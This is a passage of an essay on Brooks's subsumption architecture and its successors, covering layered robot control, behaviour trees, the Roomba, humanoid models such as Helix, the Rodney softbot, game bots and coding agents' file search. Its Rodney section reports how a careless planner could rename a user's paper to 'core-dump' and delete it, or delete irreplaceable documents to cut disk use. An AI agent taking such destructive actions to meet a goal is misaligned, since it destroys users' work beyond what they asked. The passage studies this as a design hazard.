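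By 1995 this design was nearly standard. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995), in *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, reported a "surprising consensus" among researchers applying artificial intelligence to robots on a design with a lowest layer inspired by subsumption and a traditional planner at the top. In 3T, which Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997) describe in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, the three levels use compatible description languages, so the sequencer can run the planner's output. In ATLANTIS the sequencer was in control and queried the planner when needed. According to Bryson, people used 3T on university robots, on arms that handled hazardous substances, and on maintenance robots for a planned NASA space station.

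The builders kept Brooks's fast loops, which go from sensors to motors without a central model, and kept the parts running at the same time, but they changed the meaning of "layer". Brooks's layers were competences, such as avoiding and exploring, and each one reached the motors. In the three-layer design, only the controller reaches the motors, and the layers differ in how long they take to compute. The sequencer also switches loops off, whereas Brooks's lower layers kept running beneath the higher ones. Alfred's safety routine is an exception, and is the part of Alfred most like Allen's layer 0.

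Hexmoor and Kortenkamp listed two open problems with the middle layer. No one had a principled method for turning the controller's quick, raw sensor information into the symbols a planner uses, and it was unclear how to synchronize reaction and deliberation when they run at very different speeds. Both problems recur in robots from 2025.

### Changing what Brooks left alone

Bryson's MIT doctoral thesis, *Intelligence by Design* (2001), stayed closer to Brooks. She calls it in large part an expansion of his *Intelligence Without Reason*. Her method, behavior-oriented design, keeps separate behaviours that each do their own sensing and acting. It drops the limits on storage, so each behaviour can hold whatever specialised memory it needs, including what it has learned.

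It also moves the choice between behaviours out of the wiring and into a separate module, which runs what Bryson calls a reactive plan. At the top of the plan is a short list of goals in fixed order. On each cycle, the program checks all of these goals and gives control to the highest-ranked one whose trigger condition holds, then makes a similar choice among the steps for reaching that goal. Something urgent can therefore interrupt a task halfway through. This design beat Tyrrell's results.

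Bryson's development process differs from Brooks's as much as her programs do. Brooks never altered a finished layer. Bryson's builder alternates between adding abilities and simplifying the whole system, and can move work between the plan and the behaviours. Under her process, Genghis's builders could have rewritten its flawed force-balancing modules. But a change may break something that used to work, so the builder can no longer assume, as Brooks did, that a fault is probably in the newest layer.

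### Behaviour trees

Behaviour trees came from computer games, where programmers needed characters with quick reactions and reusable abilities. The usual alternative was a finite state machine with one state per task. If any task can follow any other, a machine with 5 tasks has 20 transitions and one with 10 has 90, and removing a task means revising every transition that leads to it.

Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, a textbook, explain how the trees avoid this. The program sends a signal called a tick from the root of the tree many times a second. An action or condition that receives a tick returns one of three answers to the node above it, namely success, failure or running (a condition never returns running). The node above then determines what to tick next, so an action needs no information about what comes after it. Two kinds of node do most of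 the work:

- A Sequence ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns failure or running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A Fallback ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that returns success or running. It fails only if all of them fail.

Suppose a robot has to find a ball, approach it, grasp it and carry it to a bin. Each step is a Fallback that first checks whether the step is already done. If somebody knocks the ball out of the robot's hand on the way to the bin, the robot finds on the next tick that the ball is no longer close and goes back to approaching it. The robot doesn't have to replan, because every tick starts from the root and checks the conditions again.

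Colledanchise and Ögren prove that behaviour trees generalise the subsumption architecture. They model subsumption as a set of controllers in order of priority, each of which outputs a command and a yes-or-no signal that says whether it needs control. For two controllers, S₁ and S₂, the combined controller is:

S(x) = S₁(x) if S₁ needs to execute, and S₂(x) otherwise

where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings. To build the equivalent tree:

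1. Turn each controller into an action that sends the same command.
2. Let the action return running if the controller needs to execute, and failure if it does not. It never returns success.
3. Put the actions under one Fallback, with the highest priority on the left.

The Fallback skips every action that returns failure and stops at the first that returns running. That action is S₁ if S₁ needs control and S₂ otherwise, which matches the definition above. The paper's example has three controllers, which stop the robot if it overheats, recharge it if needed, and do other tasks. Each controller either needs control or doesn't, and the tree and the original choose the same action in all eight resulting cases. If no controller needs control, neither the tree nor the original does anything.

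The proof is correct for that definition, but the definition leaves out much of Brooks's mechanism. It fits Herbert's network, in which behaviours competed for the motors by fixed priority, but not Allen's, whose upper layers read values from inside lower ones and replaced messages on internal wires. A Fallback also does not tick the children to the right of the running one, so those actions stop, whereas Brooks's lower layers keep computing. This makes no difference if each controller depends only on the current state, as the definition assumes, but it would matter for Allen's Integrate module, which had to keep adding up wheel movements while other modules were driving.

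Subsumption and behavior trees also respond differently to crashes. When one of Brooks's higher modules stops sending messages, its override lapses within 0.08 seconds. In a simple single-threaded program, an action that hangs would stop the whole behavior tree, including the safety actions. Colledanchise and Ögren recommend running the ticks in parallel with the actions, which reduces this risk but makes the software harder to write.

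The book also covers teleo-reactive programs, which Nils Nilsson of the Shakey project proposed in 1994. These are ordered lists of rules, much like Steels's. The top rule describes the goal, and each action should eventually make the condition of some higher rule true. Nilsson stated that such a program always reaches its goal if some rule always applies and sensing and acting are free of error. Colledanchise and Ögren found a gap in this argument. An action may make its own condition false before it makes a higher one true, and control then drops to a lower rule, which may undo the progress. They therefore require that an action never make its own condition false before a higher one becomes true. Herbert's arm failed this requirement when it hid the can it was reaching for, which is why it needed the timer.

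Builders can read the priorities from the drawing and replace an action with a larger tree without changing the rest. Colledanchise and Ögren also use trees for planning. In one simulated task, a robot is moving a cube to a goal when a sphere rolls into its path, and the planner adds a branch for pushing the sphere away. If somebody else then moves the sphere, the robot skips the branch and continues without replanning. The main drawback is that so many conditions must be checked constantly, which may take a lot of time or be impossible when a check requires slow sensing.

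### The Roomba

Layered reactive control reached millions of homes in the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that went on sale in September 2002. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made it, and the company's long-time chief executive, Colin Angle, had written up the robot Tooth. Joe Jones, who had worked at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, proposed the machine in 1999 with his colleague Paul Sandin. Jones (2020) recalls in *Don't Fear the Robot* that the managers gave them $10,000 and two weeks to build a prototype.

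According to Jones, the program needs at least two behaviours. Cruise uses no sensor input and constantly sends the motors a command to drive forward. Escape reads two switches on the front bumper. If the left switch closes, it sends a command to spin the robot to the right, and if the right switch closes, to the left. If neither is closed, it sends nothing. When both behaviours send commands, a piece of code called an arbiter passes on Escape's, which has the higher priority. The finished product had more behaviours, but Jones says the principle was the same.

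This is almost exactly the structure in Colledanchise and Ögren's proof, with Escape on the left of the Fallback and Cruise on the right. It is subsumption only in the looser sense, because neither behaviour interferes with the other's internal workings. The order of priority is also the reverse of Allen's, since the protective behaviour takes complete precedence. This is safe because the robot is round and has its wheels on the diameter, so it can always spin in place to get away from an object.

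The robot did not record where it had been. People advised Jones to have it remember, but it would have needed sensors to work out its position, and around 2000 these would have added more than $1,000 to its cost. So it relied on random movement and time. If its path fell on the floor completely at random, then after it had swept an area k times the size of the floor, the fraction still dirty would be about e⁻ᵏ. Sweeping an area equal to the whole floor would leave 37 percent untouched, three times that area would leave 5 percent, and five times would leave less than 1 percent. A machine that cleaned in neat rows would need little more than one pass. Real bouncing paths are not perfectly random, and the places behind chair legs get cleaned less than average.

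Thirteen years later, iRobot added a map with the Roomba 980. iRobot (2015) announced it as its first with visual localisation, working out its position from camera images, and said that more than 14 million of its robots were already in people's homes. MIT Technology Review (2015) described the older approach as effective but "hardly very efficient or intelligent". iRobot (2025) gave its new range mapping by lidar, a laser range-finder. In July 2026, iRobot (2026) listed a model that builds 3D maps of the home at $999.99, including a dock that washes the mop, which is less than position sensors alone would have added to the cost of a robot in 2000.

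The Roomba is the best evidence that a robot can do a useful job for years without a model of its surroundings. A random path was good enough to sell, but builders add a map because it shortens the cleaning and lets the owner send the robot to a particular room. Brooks's 1986 list of competence levels put maps at level 3, above wandering and exploring, and iRobot added abilities in roughly that order. The price of sensors seems to have determined the timing more than any argument about representation.

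### Slow models above fast ones

Several humanoid robots now pair a vision-language model, a large neural network that takes in images and text, with a smaller network that produces the motor commands. The large network can follow an instruction such as "put the groceries away", but it is too slow to control a hand directly. In Helix, which the humanoid robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, the large network has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second, while the small one has 80 million and sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second. The two parts of NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, run 10 and 120 times a second. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from the same month, the large part runs in a data centre and answers in less than 160 milliseconds, while a small part on the robot issues 50 commands a second.

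In Helix, the large network reads the camera images and the instruction and writes a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into shared memory. The small network reads the latest vector along with fresh camera images and joint positions. It doesn't wait for a new vector before acting, so when the vector updates 8 times a second, the small network sends about 25 commands per update. If a cup slips, the small network can react to the new image within a few thousandths of a second, before the large one has produced a new vector.

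Some of this resembles Allen. Each part runs at its own pace, and a new message overwrites an old one without acknowledgement, as in the one-message buffers of 1986. The fast part reads the sensors itself and acts without consulting a central description of the room.

The differences are larger. Only the small network in Helix sends commands, and the vector adjusts what that network does, so no layer suppresses or inhibits another. This is closer to the advice that Tooth's upper layers gave to its lower ones. Helix is divided by speed, as Gat's design was, but Figure trained both networks together instead of finishing the fast one first, so the small network learned to act on the large one's vectors. Brooks could remove Genghis's upper layers and still have a simpler robot that worked, which a builder can't do with Helix. An override in subsumption lapses when the upper layer crashes, but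 Helix's small network would keep following the last vector in memory unless somebody had added a time limit.

Training the parts together offers an answer to both of Hexmoor and Kortenkamp's problems. Nobody has to design a representation that suits both the fast and the slow parts, because training determines the vector's form. To keep the two parts synchronized, Figure fed the large network slightly older images than the small one during training, matching the delay on the real robot. However, people can't read the vector. An engineer could look at Alfred's sequencer and see which behaviour it had chosen and why, which is much harder with Helix.

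In January 2026 Figure added a third part, System 0, underneath the other two. It runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the whole body balanced while carrying out the movements that the small network requests. Figure trained it separately, on recordings of human movement and in simulation, which makes it the part most like one of Brooks's bottom layers. Staying upright is a competence in its own right, and any layer built on top can use it. But the layer above still sends it targets instead of overriding the signals on its wires.

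## The first software agents and the argument about bodies

Brooks thought that programs without bodies were poorly suited to studying intelligence. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he based his work on the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world. This requires connecting the system to the world through sensors and actuators. It must get all its knowledge from the sensors and eventually express all its goals as physical action. Typed input and output, he wrote, "are no longer of interest".

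Brooks was arguing against the symbol system hypothesis, the view that intelligence consists of operating on symbols without regard to their meaning. He objected that the right symbols depend on the task. In the monkey-and-bananas puzzle, a standard planning exercise, a program receives facts about boxes, bananas and what is above what. It can work out from these facts how to reach the bananas, but not whether they are rotten. Whoever wrote the description had already done a large part of the work by deciding which facts mattered. A robot's builder can't skip that part, because a sonar measures only distances.

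Taken strictly, the hypothesis rules out any program that only reads and writes text. But in *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks separated two properties that his robots combined. A situated system responds to the "here and now" of its surroundings instead of to an abstract description. An embodied system has a physical body and gets immediate feedback from its own actions. An airline reservation system is situated because its responses change with its database, but it is not embodied because it deals with the world only through messages. A spray-painting robot is the reverse, because it corrects for gravity but repeats the same motions whatever object is in front of it. By Brooks's own account, then, software can be situated, and that property matters more for doing without a central model, which requires only that the agent can read the world whenever it needs to.

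### Etzioni's reply

Etzioni accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should build complete agents and put them in real environments, but he said a real environment need not be physical. An operating system or a database exists whether or not anyone is doing research on it, and other people use and change it while the agent is working. By contrast, a simulated room contains only the difficulties that the researcher thought to include.

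Etzioni then argued that software was more practical to work with, because experiments cost less, take less effort and require less expertise. Etzioni and colleagues added that other researchers can easily obtain a program and repeat the results, which would have been hard with robots such as Allen or Herbert. Software also spares researchers problems such as sensor noise and the representation of shapes and liquids. Etzioni concluded that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for artificial intelligence, but he proposed software as a complement to them, not a replacement.

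Brooks could have accepted most of this, but not the claim that the omitted problems were "peripheral", because he thought perception and movement were the hard part of intelligence. Etzioni thought robots pulled researchers away from the core problems, such as planning with incomplete information, and towards the mechanics of seeing and moving. An explanation of how animals became intelligent leaves out too much if it omits perception, but there is no reason to make an agent that does useful work on a computer solve problems that its environment doesn't contain.

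### Rodney

Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built an agent for the UNIX operating system and named it Rodney, presumably after Brooks. It could watch a bulletin board and display any message containing the word "bicycle", keep all the files in a directory readable by a group of users, or compress large old files at midnight. It had four main parts:

- The goal manager took requests from the user, kept a list of events to watch for, and called the planner periodically.
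- The planner worked out which commands would satisfy a goal.
- The executor sent the commands to UNIX and interpreted the output.
- The model manager was the central store for what the authors called Rodney's beliefs, which covered both the state of the world and the effects of each command.

Rodney's design is much closer to Shakey's than to Allen's. Its planner had descriptions of more than forty UNIX commands, each with its conditions and effects, much like the actions in STRIPS. Rodney's developers wrote that, unlike a "Brooksian Creature", a softbot did not merely follow instincts programmed into it. A person could give it a new job by stating a goal.

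Even so, they held that no one could give it a complete and correct model of its environment. UNIX machines connected to the Internet were too numerous for any agent to know the names of all their files. People also kept logging in and out, renaming files and connecting new machines, so a belief that was true when Rodney stored it could soon be false. STRIPS had assumed complete and correct information, but Rodney's planner marked each statement as true, false or unknown, and distinguished commands that change the world from commands that only report on it. The description of the word-count command, for example, specified that running it would reveal the number of characters in a file, but not what the number would be.

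A planner with incomplete information can prepare a branch for every possibility, make an assumption and replan if it proves wrong, or gather information while it is still planning. If a user wants a file from a remote machine with unfamiliar directories, a plan with a branch for every possible arrangement of directories would be far too large. The planner might sensibly assume that the file is readable, but it has no good basis for assuming where the file is. Rodney therefore began with a partial plan, ran a command to list a directory, added the names it found to its model and continued planning.

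Rodney's planner was a modified version of SNLP, which always finds a plan if there is one and never produces an incorrect plan. Its developers admitted that executing commands partway through planning "plays havoc" with these guarantees. A command that has already run can't be moved to a later point in the plan, and it may reveal files that the planner had not considered. When a command failed, Rodney returned to its last choice and tried another option, without checking whether its description of the command or its picture of the world was wrong.

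Combining planning with sensing also allowed a new kind of mistake, which the authors illustrated with a file named core-dump. Suppose the user wants Rodney to find this file and delete it:

1. The planner has to make the statement "this file has the name core-dump" true of some file.
2. One way is to search the directories until such a file turns up.
3. Another way is to rename any convenient file, such as the user's paper, to core-dump. This takes a single command.
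4. A careless planner renames the paper. The statement is now true, so it goes on to delete the file with that name.

Rodney avoided this by using different types of goals. A "satisfy" goal could be achieved by any means. For a "find-out" goal, the planner had to discover whether a statement was true without changing the answer. A "hands-off" goal forbade the plan to change something, and could be used to stop Rodney from deleting any files. Shakey's planner did not need these types because it assumed its model already held all the relevant facts.

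These types don't fully solve an example in Etzioni and Weld's *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), in which a softbot asked to bring disk use below 90 percent might delete irreplaceable documents. That plan would be correct because it achieves the goal, so a planner that produces only correct plans could still choose it. Etzioni and Weld proposed that a softbot should refuse to make destructive changes, but had not yet implemented this. Herbert could not have made either mistake, because it had no stored statement to make true by an unexpected route, but it also could not have accepted the request.

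### What the two camps disagreed about

Brooks and Etzioni both expected their agents to sense constantly, because any complete description of the environment would be out of reach and soon out of date. They disagreed about whether an agent should also store beliefs and explicit goals. One task in Etzioni and Weld's paper shows when stored beliefs help. To find the e-mail address of the researcher David McAllester, the softbot could use a directory service that required the name of his institution. The softbot would therefore search a bibliographic database for one of his technical reports, read the institution from it and pass that to the directory service. It had to store the institution's name between the two steps and keep track of what it was for.

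Storing a belief is riskier when the agent could easily ask again. If the softbot had to send a memo to "Mitchell" at Carnegie Mellon University, it would look up everyone there named Mitchell, ask the user to choose if there were several, and record that it knew all the Mitchells at the university. The record would become false as soon as another Mitchell arrived. An agent built on Brooks's principles would repeat the search every time, which takes one command here.

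An agent can do some of Rodney's jobs without stored beliefs or explicit goals. *Control Structures for Software Agents* (Song, 1997) describes SUMPY, an agent Song built with the subsumption architecture to save disk space on a UNIX system. It wandered from directory to directory, compressing some files and backing up others. One layer restricted it to times when the computer was not busy, much as Genghis's prowl module kept the robot still until something moved. Song could add a new maintenance task without modifying the layers for earlier ones, so Brooks's rule about finished layers worked in software too, at least for chores that hardly interfere with each other.

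SUMPY and Rodney could therefore do almost the same job by opposite methods. SUMPY would not need a record of which files it had compressed, because the next directory listing would show them. Herbert used its hand in the same way. But to get something new from SUMPY, a user needed a programmer to write another layer, whereas a user of Rodney could state a new goal.

Song built a later agent, VMattie, on a different design, an extended version of Pattie Maes's behaviour network with variables that could stand for different things at different times. VMattie collected information about seminars from people by e-mail, wrote the weekly announcement and sent it to a mailing list that it kept up to date. It probably needed variables to keep facts about several seminars separate, since the details of a seminar might arrive in several messages from different people, whereas a file has its size and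 date attached to it.

### Whether a program can have a body

Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, accepted that an intelligent system must be embodied but denied that it needs a physical body. He required only that it be an autonomous agent "structurally coupled" with its environment, meaning that it can sense what is relevant to its needs and act to meet them. He defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later through its actions.

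Franklin and Graesser (1996) had proposed this definition in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* to separate software agents from ordinary programs. Franklin's example of an ordinary program is one that prints payroll checks. The person who runs it is acting, and the program is a tool, like a carpenter's hammer. A thermostat qualifies as an agent because it acts to keep the temperature within a range and then senses the result. Its agenda can be built into the mechanism, as SUMPY's agendas were. Franklin also advised designers to sample the environment often and model it only when they had to, advice he credited partly to Brooks.

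Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues gave a much broader definition of embodiment in *On Bots and Bacteria*. They count a system as embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some states of each can disturb the state of the other. The environment can be of any kind, and embodiment is a matter of degree. One measure they suggested was the complexity of all the possible interactions between system and environment.

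These definitions give different results for three kinds of program. The first is a shell script, a short list of UNIX commands, that compresses every file above 10 megabytes in one directory and then stops. The second is a web crawler, which follows links from page to page and saves copies. The third is Rodney.

| Definition | Shell script | Web crawler | Rodney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks: has a physical body | No | No | No |
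| Franklin: is an autonomous agent | No, it stops before its actions can affect what it senses | Yes, the links it follows determine what it reads next | Yes |
| Quick and colleagues: program and environment can disturb each other | Yes, while it runs | Yes, though its effect on the Web is slight | Yes |

Franklin's definition gives the most useful answers, but small changes can affect whether a program counts as an agent. If a timer runs the script every night, the script's work affects what it finds the next night, because it has already compressed the old files. The script and timer together are then much like a thermostat. Franklin would probably accept them as a very simple agent, but then being embodied in his sense is no evidence of intelligence.

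The definition in *On Bots and Bacteria* has a worse problem, because it excludes almost nothing. Ziemke, in *Are Robots Embodied?*, gives the example of an Antarctic granite outcrop. The wind wears the granite away and the granite alters the flow of the wind, so it is embodied by that definition. Quick and colleagues could answer that its degree of embodiment is low, but they had not yet measured the degree for any system. Their own program, Phenomorph, was a web crawler that imitated the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight ahead when it meets nutrients and otherwise tumbles to face a random direction. Phenomorph treated words chosen by the user as nutrients and followed links in ways meant to mimic swimming and tumbling. It responded to what was on the pages but could not yet find its way towards the information the user wanted.

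Requiring a physical body doesn't rule out the granite outcrop either, since granite is physical. Ziemke points out that Brooks's version is narrower because it requires sensors and actuators. Some writers are stricter and require a body shaped at least partly like an organism's. The strictest view, which has roots in theoretical biology, allows only living things, so it would exclude Brooks's robots as well as Etzioni's softbots.

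Choosing a definition doesn't settle whether Brooks's architecture works in software. The architecture needs an environment that the program can read at any time and that shows the effects of its actions in later readings. SUMPY had such an environment without having a body. Brooks's complaint about typed symbols is also weaker in UNIX than in the monkey puzzle. The operating system uses a file's name to find the file, so the name is not somebody's summary of it. The complaint is stronger when the text refers to something outside the computer. A search for "Mitchell" returns computer accounts, and the softbot can't directly check whether any of them belongs to the right person.

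### Simulated soccer

Simulated soccer is a harder test than file maintenance because the ball and the other players keep moving. In *Team GAMMA*, Noda programmed the players with what he called a dynamic subsumption architecture. He thought fixed layers were difficult or inefficient to use because a player should react to the same ball differently depending on whether its team is attacking or defending.

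Each player ran several processes at once. The command process sent instructions to the simulator, which accepted only one every 100 milliseconds. The command process's program was a list of "cells", each containing named definitions. When two cells defined the same name, the one in the higher layer took effect. A separate action process watched the field and changed the list. If the ball was less than 2 units away and the goal less than 10, it inserted the cell for shooting. If the ball was that close but the goal was not, it inserted the cell for dribbling, and otherwise the cell for chasing the ball.

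A cell could also replace a small part of another cell. The chasing cell turned the player towards whatever "target" referred to, normally the ball, and made the player dash. If something was in the way, another process inserted a cell named "avoid", which redefined "target" as a direction 60 degrees to one side. The player dashed in that direction, and the avoid cell removed itself after one use, so the player headed for the ball again on the next cycle. This is quite close to suppression on one of Brooks's wires, because the new cell changed one value while the rest of the chasing program ran as before.

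The timing of an override also mattered. When a player lost sight of the ball, one process interrupted the chase to look around for it. Chasing consisted of a turn followed by a dash, and if the interruption came between them, the player would turn to look for the ball and then dash in whatever direction it was facing. Noda therefore let this interruption take effect only at the start of a complete cycle. A teammate's request for the player's position could interrupt at any point, because answering it didn't turn the player.

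The command process could keep sending instructions while the action process was still thinking, which Noda considered the architecture's main merit. But in an important departure from Brooks's design, a cell stayed in the list until some process removed it. If the action process crashed while the player was chasing the ball, the player would keep chasing, even with the ball at its feet in front of the goal. Brooks's later overrides would have lapsed within a fraction of a second. *Dynamic subsumption architecture for programming intelligent agents* (Nakashima and Noda, 1998) describes their version as more flexible and efficient than the original. *Team GAMMA* reports no match results, though, so its evidence is mostly that the players were convenient to program.

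### Characters in video games

Game developers had reason to want simple control programs, because a game has to update many times a second and its graphics take most of the computer's time. In *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques*, Khoo, Dunham and colleagues described two such programs they wrote for computer-controlled players, or bots, in the shooting game *Half-Life*. The first, Ledgewalker, checked a list of behaviours in order of priority, from shooting at a visible enemy down to wandering, and carried out the first active one. The bot could also reload or change weapons while moving, because those behaviours had a separate list.

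This is subsumption only in the looser sense, like Steels's rules for collecting rocks. The second bot, Groo, came a little closer to Brooks's separate wires. The game required a value for each of eleven controls, and Groo's designers gave most of them their own behaviour, so the bot could retreat, shoot and duck at once.

Each copy of Ledgewalker used 436 bytes of memory while running, and 32 copies, the most the game allowed, ran on one machine. Khoo and colleagues reported that each bot took 3 milliseconds of every 100-millisecond update, and calculated that the processor could handle more than a hundred bots. Their arithmetic seems wrong, because 3 milliseconds is 3 percent of an update, not the 0.3 percent they gave. At 3 percent each, the processor could handle about 33 bots. In one test the system ran for more than two weeks without failing.

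Some experienced players thought the bots behaved like people, but the team did no formal study. Players also tend to credit bots with more skill than they have. In the original *Half-Life*, enemy marines shouted phrases such as "cover me!" at random while each fought independently, and players often took this for skilful teamwork. Bots can therefore succeed as entertainment without being good at the task. The team thought the greatest weakness of their method was that it made reasoning and planning "both difficult and clumsy".

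Heckel (2011), in *Dynamic Behavior-Based Control and World-Embedded Knowledge for Interactive Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with this weakness in a way that is rarely open to a robot builder. Each layer had a trigger, a behaviour, and a policy that determined whether the layer replaced the commands of the layers below or let them through. Heckel accepted that characters controlled this way could get stuck behind a U-shaped obstacle, because getting out requires moving away from the goal. They might also take the shortest route through a dangerous area, or all attack from the same side.

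Heckel's remedy was partly to put the missing knowledge into the game world. Brooks had to take his laboratory as it was, apart from asking people to walk slowly, but a game designer can attach information to an object about what a character can do with it. The character learns this by sensing the object and needs no model of its own. Heckel found that this greatly reduced the work of building characters and made them more effective. He also let characters pass behaviours to one another while the game was running, which produced teams that adapted to changes.

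Triad City (2014), a blog by the developers of an online game, describes characters with "subsumption" behaviours who go about their daily business unpredictably, including judges who go home from court at night. The game's writers can easily make each character different without having to deal with the underlying AI.

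## What changes when the world is a screen or an API

A game designer can arrange a world to suit simple characters, while an agent that works through an ordinary browser, file system or web service has to take its surroundings as they are, as Allen did. But Brooks's robots had several advantages, only some of which software agents share. A robot could easily sense its surroundings many times a second. People and obstacles moved smoothly, so a slightly old reading was still nearly right. The software could blend two commands into one. A robot could correct a small error with its next movement, and most of what mattered was within range of its sensors.

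### Cheap readings, expensive decisions

Genghis's modules ticked about every 0.04 seconds. A program can usually read a small file on its own computer faster than that, and the reading has no noise. For an agent made of fixed rules, such as SUMPY, sensing is therefore at least as easy as it was for a robot.

A language-model agent can fetch a reading just as quickly, but a large model has to process it before the agent can act. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate web browsers in *Atomicity for Agents* and put the time for one such step at 5 to 15 seconds. At 10 seconds a step, one of Genghis's modules would tick 250 times between the agent's actions.

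Coding agents run at a similar pace. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared three agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on 91 programming tasks. The fastest agent averaged 28 turns, 4.5 minutes and $1.15 per task, or about 10 seconds and 4 cents a turn. At that price, choosing a new action 25 times a second would cost about $60 a minute, if the model could answer that quickly. Frequent sensing in software is affordable only if ordinary code does it and the model makes the occasional decisions.

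Software agents also accumulate old readings. Brooks's 1986 modules had one-message buffers in which a new message overwrote the old one, so a module never held two versions of the same sonar result. The usual language-model loop adds each result to the text that the model receives, so after an edit that text may contain both the old and new versions of a file. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that models recall information less accurately as this text grows. One of its remedies is to clear the results of old commands, which makes the agent a little more like Brooks's modules.

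### Reading the file again

Brooks's principle that the world is its own best model carries over well to files and databases. Suppose a coding agent read a settings file twenty turns ago and now has to change one line. A colleague or the agent itself may have edited the file since then, and the agent can reopen it with one command. Similarly, before telling a customer that a parcel has not left the warehouse, an agent can look up the order again instead of relying on what it read earlier.

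Anthropic's guidance recommends much the same habit, which it calls "just in time". The agent keeps light references, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and loads the contents only when it needs them. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, finds files with the standard tools glob, which matches file names, and grep, which matches text inside files. Anthropic argues that this avoids out-of-date indexes, but concedes that searching at run time is slower than fetching prepared data. Claude Code still loads a file of project notes at the start. According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), most commercial coding assistants search with grep first.

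The alternative is to build an index in advance. A program cuts the code into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. When the agent submits a query, the index returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Some indexes also record which functions call which. An index is a central model of the code, much as Shakey's statements were a central model of its rooms, and it too can become false when the code changes. Comparing the two methods is therefore close to a test of Brooks's principle in software, and the index has done better than the principle might suggest.

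Bhola and colleagues tested a coding agent called SuperCoder with its index and again with only the two index tools removed, then compared both versions with OpenCode, a separate agent that relies on grep. Each agent attempted every task three times.

| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| A relevant file among the first five the agent turned to | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
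| Average turns | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

The gain from switching the index on is statistically solid. The lead over OpenCode is not, since a gap that large would turn up by chance about nine times in a hundred if the two agents were equally good. The two agents without an index also differ a great deal in how well they find files. SuperCoder had grep too, so some of the index's benefit may come from SuperCoder being poor at searching without it. Bhola and colleagues also make SuperCoder. (They released their results and the list of runs they excluded, which helps.)

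Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, found a larger difference. They put 720 questions about 15 Python projects to two kinds of agent, each run with four models. One searched an index, and the other had a planner that sent a sub-agent to search the live files and report back. The index agent answered 65.2 percent correctly and the planner agent 46.2 percent, and the index agent cost less than half as much per correct answer. Much of the difference came from Gemini 3 Flash, where the gap was about 50 points, compared with 6 to 11 points for the other three models.

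The live-search agent also had to pass its findings from one part to another, so this test did not isolate the effect of live reading. The largest share of its failures, 41.8 percent, happened at that hand-off, and these usually led to a fluent, confident and wrong answer. Connell had avoided such messages in Herbert, whose behaviours sensed the can for themselves. A planner could do something similar by opening the file its sub-agent had found, though the model would then have more text to process.

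Other comparisons found smaller effects. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 96 tasks with either a plain shell and grep, a keyword index, an embedding index or a program that chose between search methods. They ran no tests and counted a task as correct if the agent edited exactly the right files. The share of correct tasks differed by no more than about 0.04 between tools. On 30 of the tasks, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across setups with different language models. GitHub reported in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) that searching by meaning made its agent 2 percent faster, with no change in quality.

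Cursor sells a code editor with its own index. Its study *Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, found that adding the index to grep raised accuracy on questions about code by an average of 12.5 percent. In tests on Cursor's users, the share of the agent's code that stayed in the project rose by only 0.3 percent, or by 2.6 percent in projects with at least 1,000 files. The bigger gain in large projects makes sense, since there is more to search, but Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that the index's lead shrank as projects grew.

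Xue and colleagues explain why grep does so well in practice when it lags on benchmarks. Keyword search works if the agent has the right word. In one example, a programmer reported that a pandas function would not accept an input that its documentation allowed. The words "DOC" and "docs" in the report made keyword search rank documentation files higher, and the file that needed changing came eighth. The embedding index ranked that file first. With the report reworded to describe the function's behaviour, keyword search ranked the file first and the embedding index ranked it seventh. When the researchers had a language model add likely names from the code to each query, keyword search matched or beat the embedding index on all four main query sets. A coding agent that thinks up its own search terms gets much of this benefit without an index.

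How an agent receives search results can matter as much as the search method. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embeddings on 116 questions about long conversations, so its results may not apply to code. When search results went straight into the model's context, grep scored higher with every combination of agent program and model. When they went into files that the agent had to open, embeddings scored higher in five of the ten combinations. That change alone reduced the grep score of OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 from 93.1 to 55.2 percent.

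Neither Bhola and colleagues nor Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested an out-of-date index, the case where live reading should help most. Every run of SuperCoder began with a fresh copy of the project, and the 720 questions involved no editing. The experiments do support using a stored model to find things. The agent can then open the live file before changing it, as SuperCoder does. Toto similarly chose its route from a map but relied on its sonar to avoid the furniture. An index can also be kept fairly fresh. SuperCoder reprocesses only the chunks that have changed and flags results that may be out of date.

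### Changes between looking and acting

A person walking towards Genghis would move about 6 centimetres in one tick, so a command based on the previous reading would still be nearly right. A web page can change completely in an instant. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent looks at the Forbes home page and chooses where to click to continue reading. While the model is still working, an advertisement loads on top of that spot, and the click opens the advertisement.

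They define the failure precisely. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks, and s₂ its state when the action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The action goes wrong when

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

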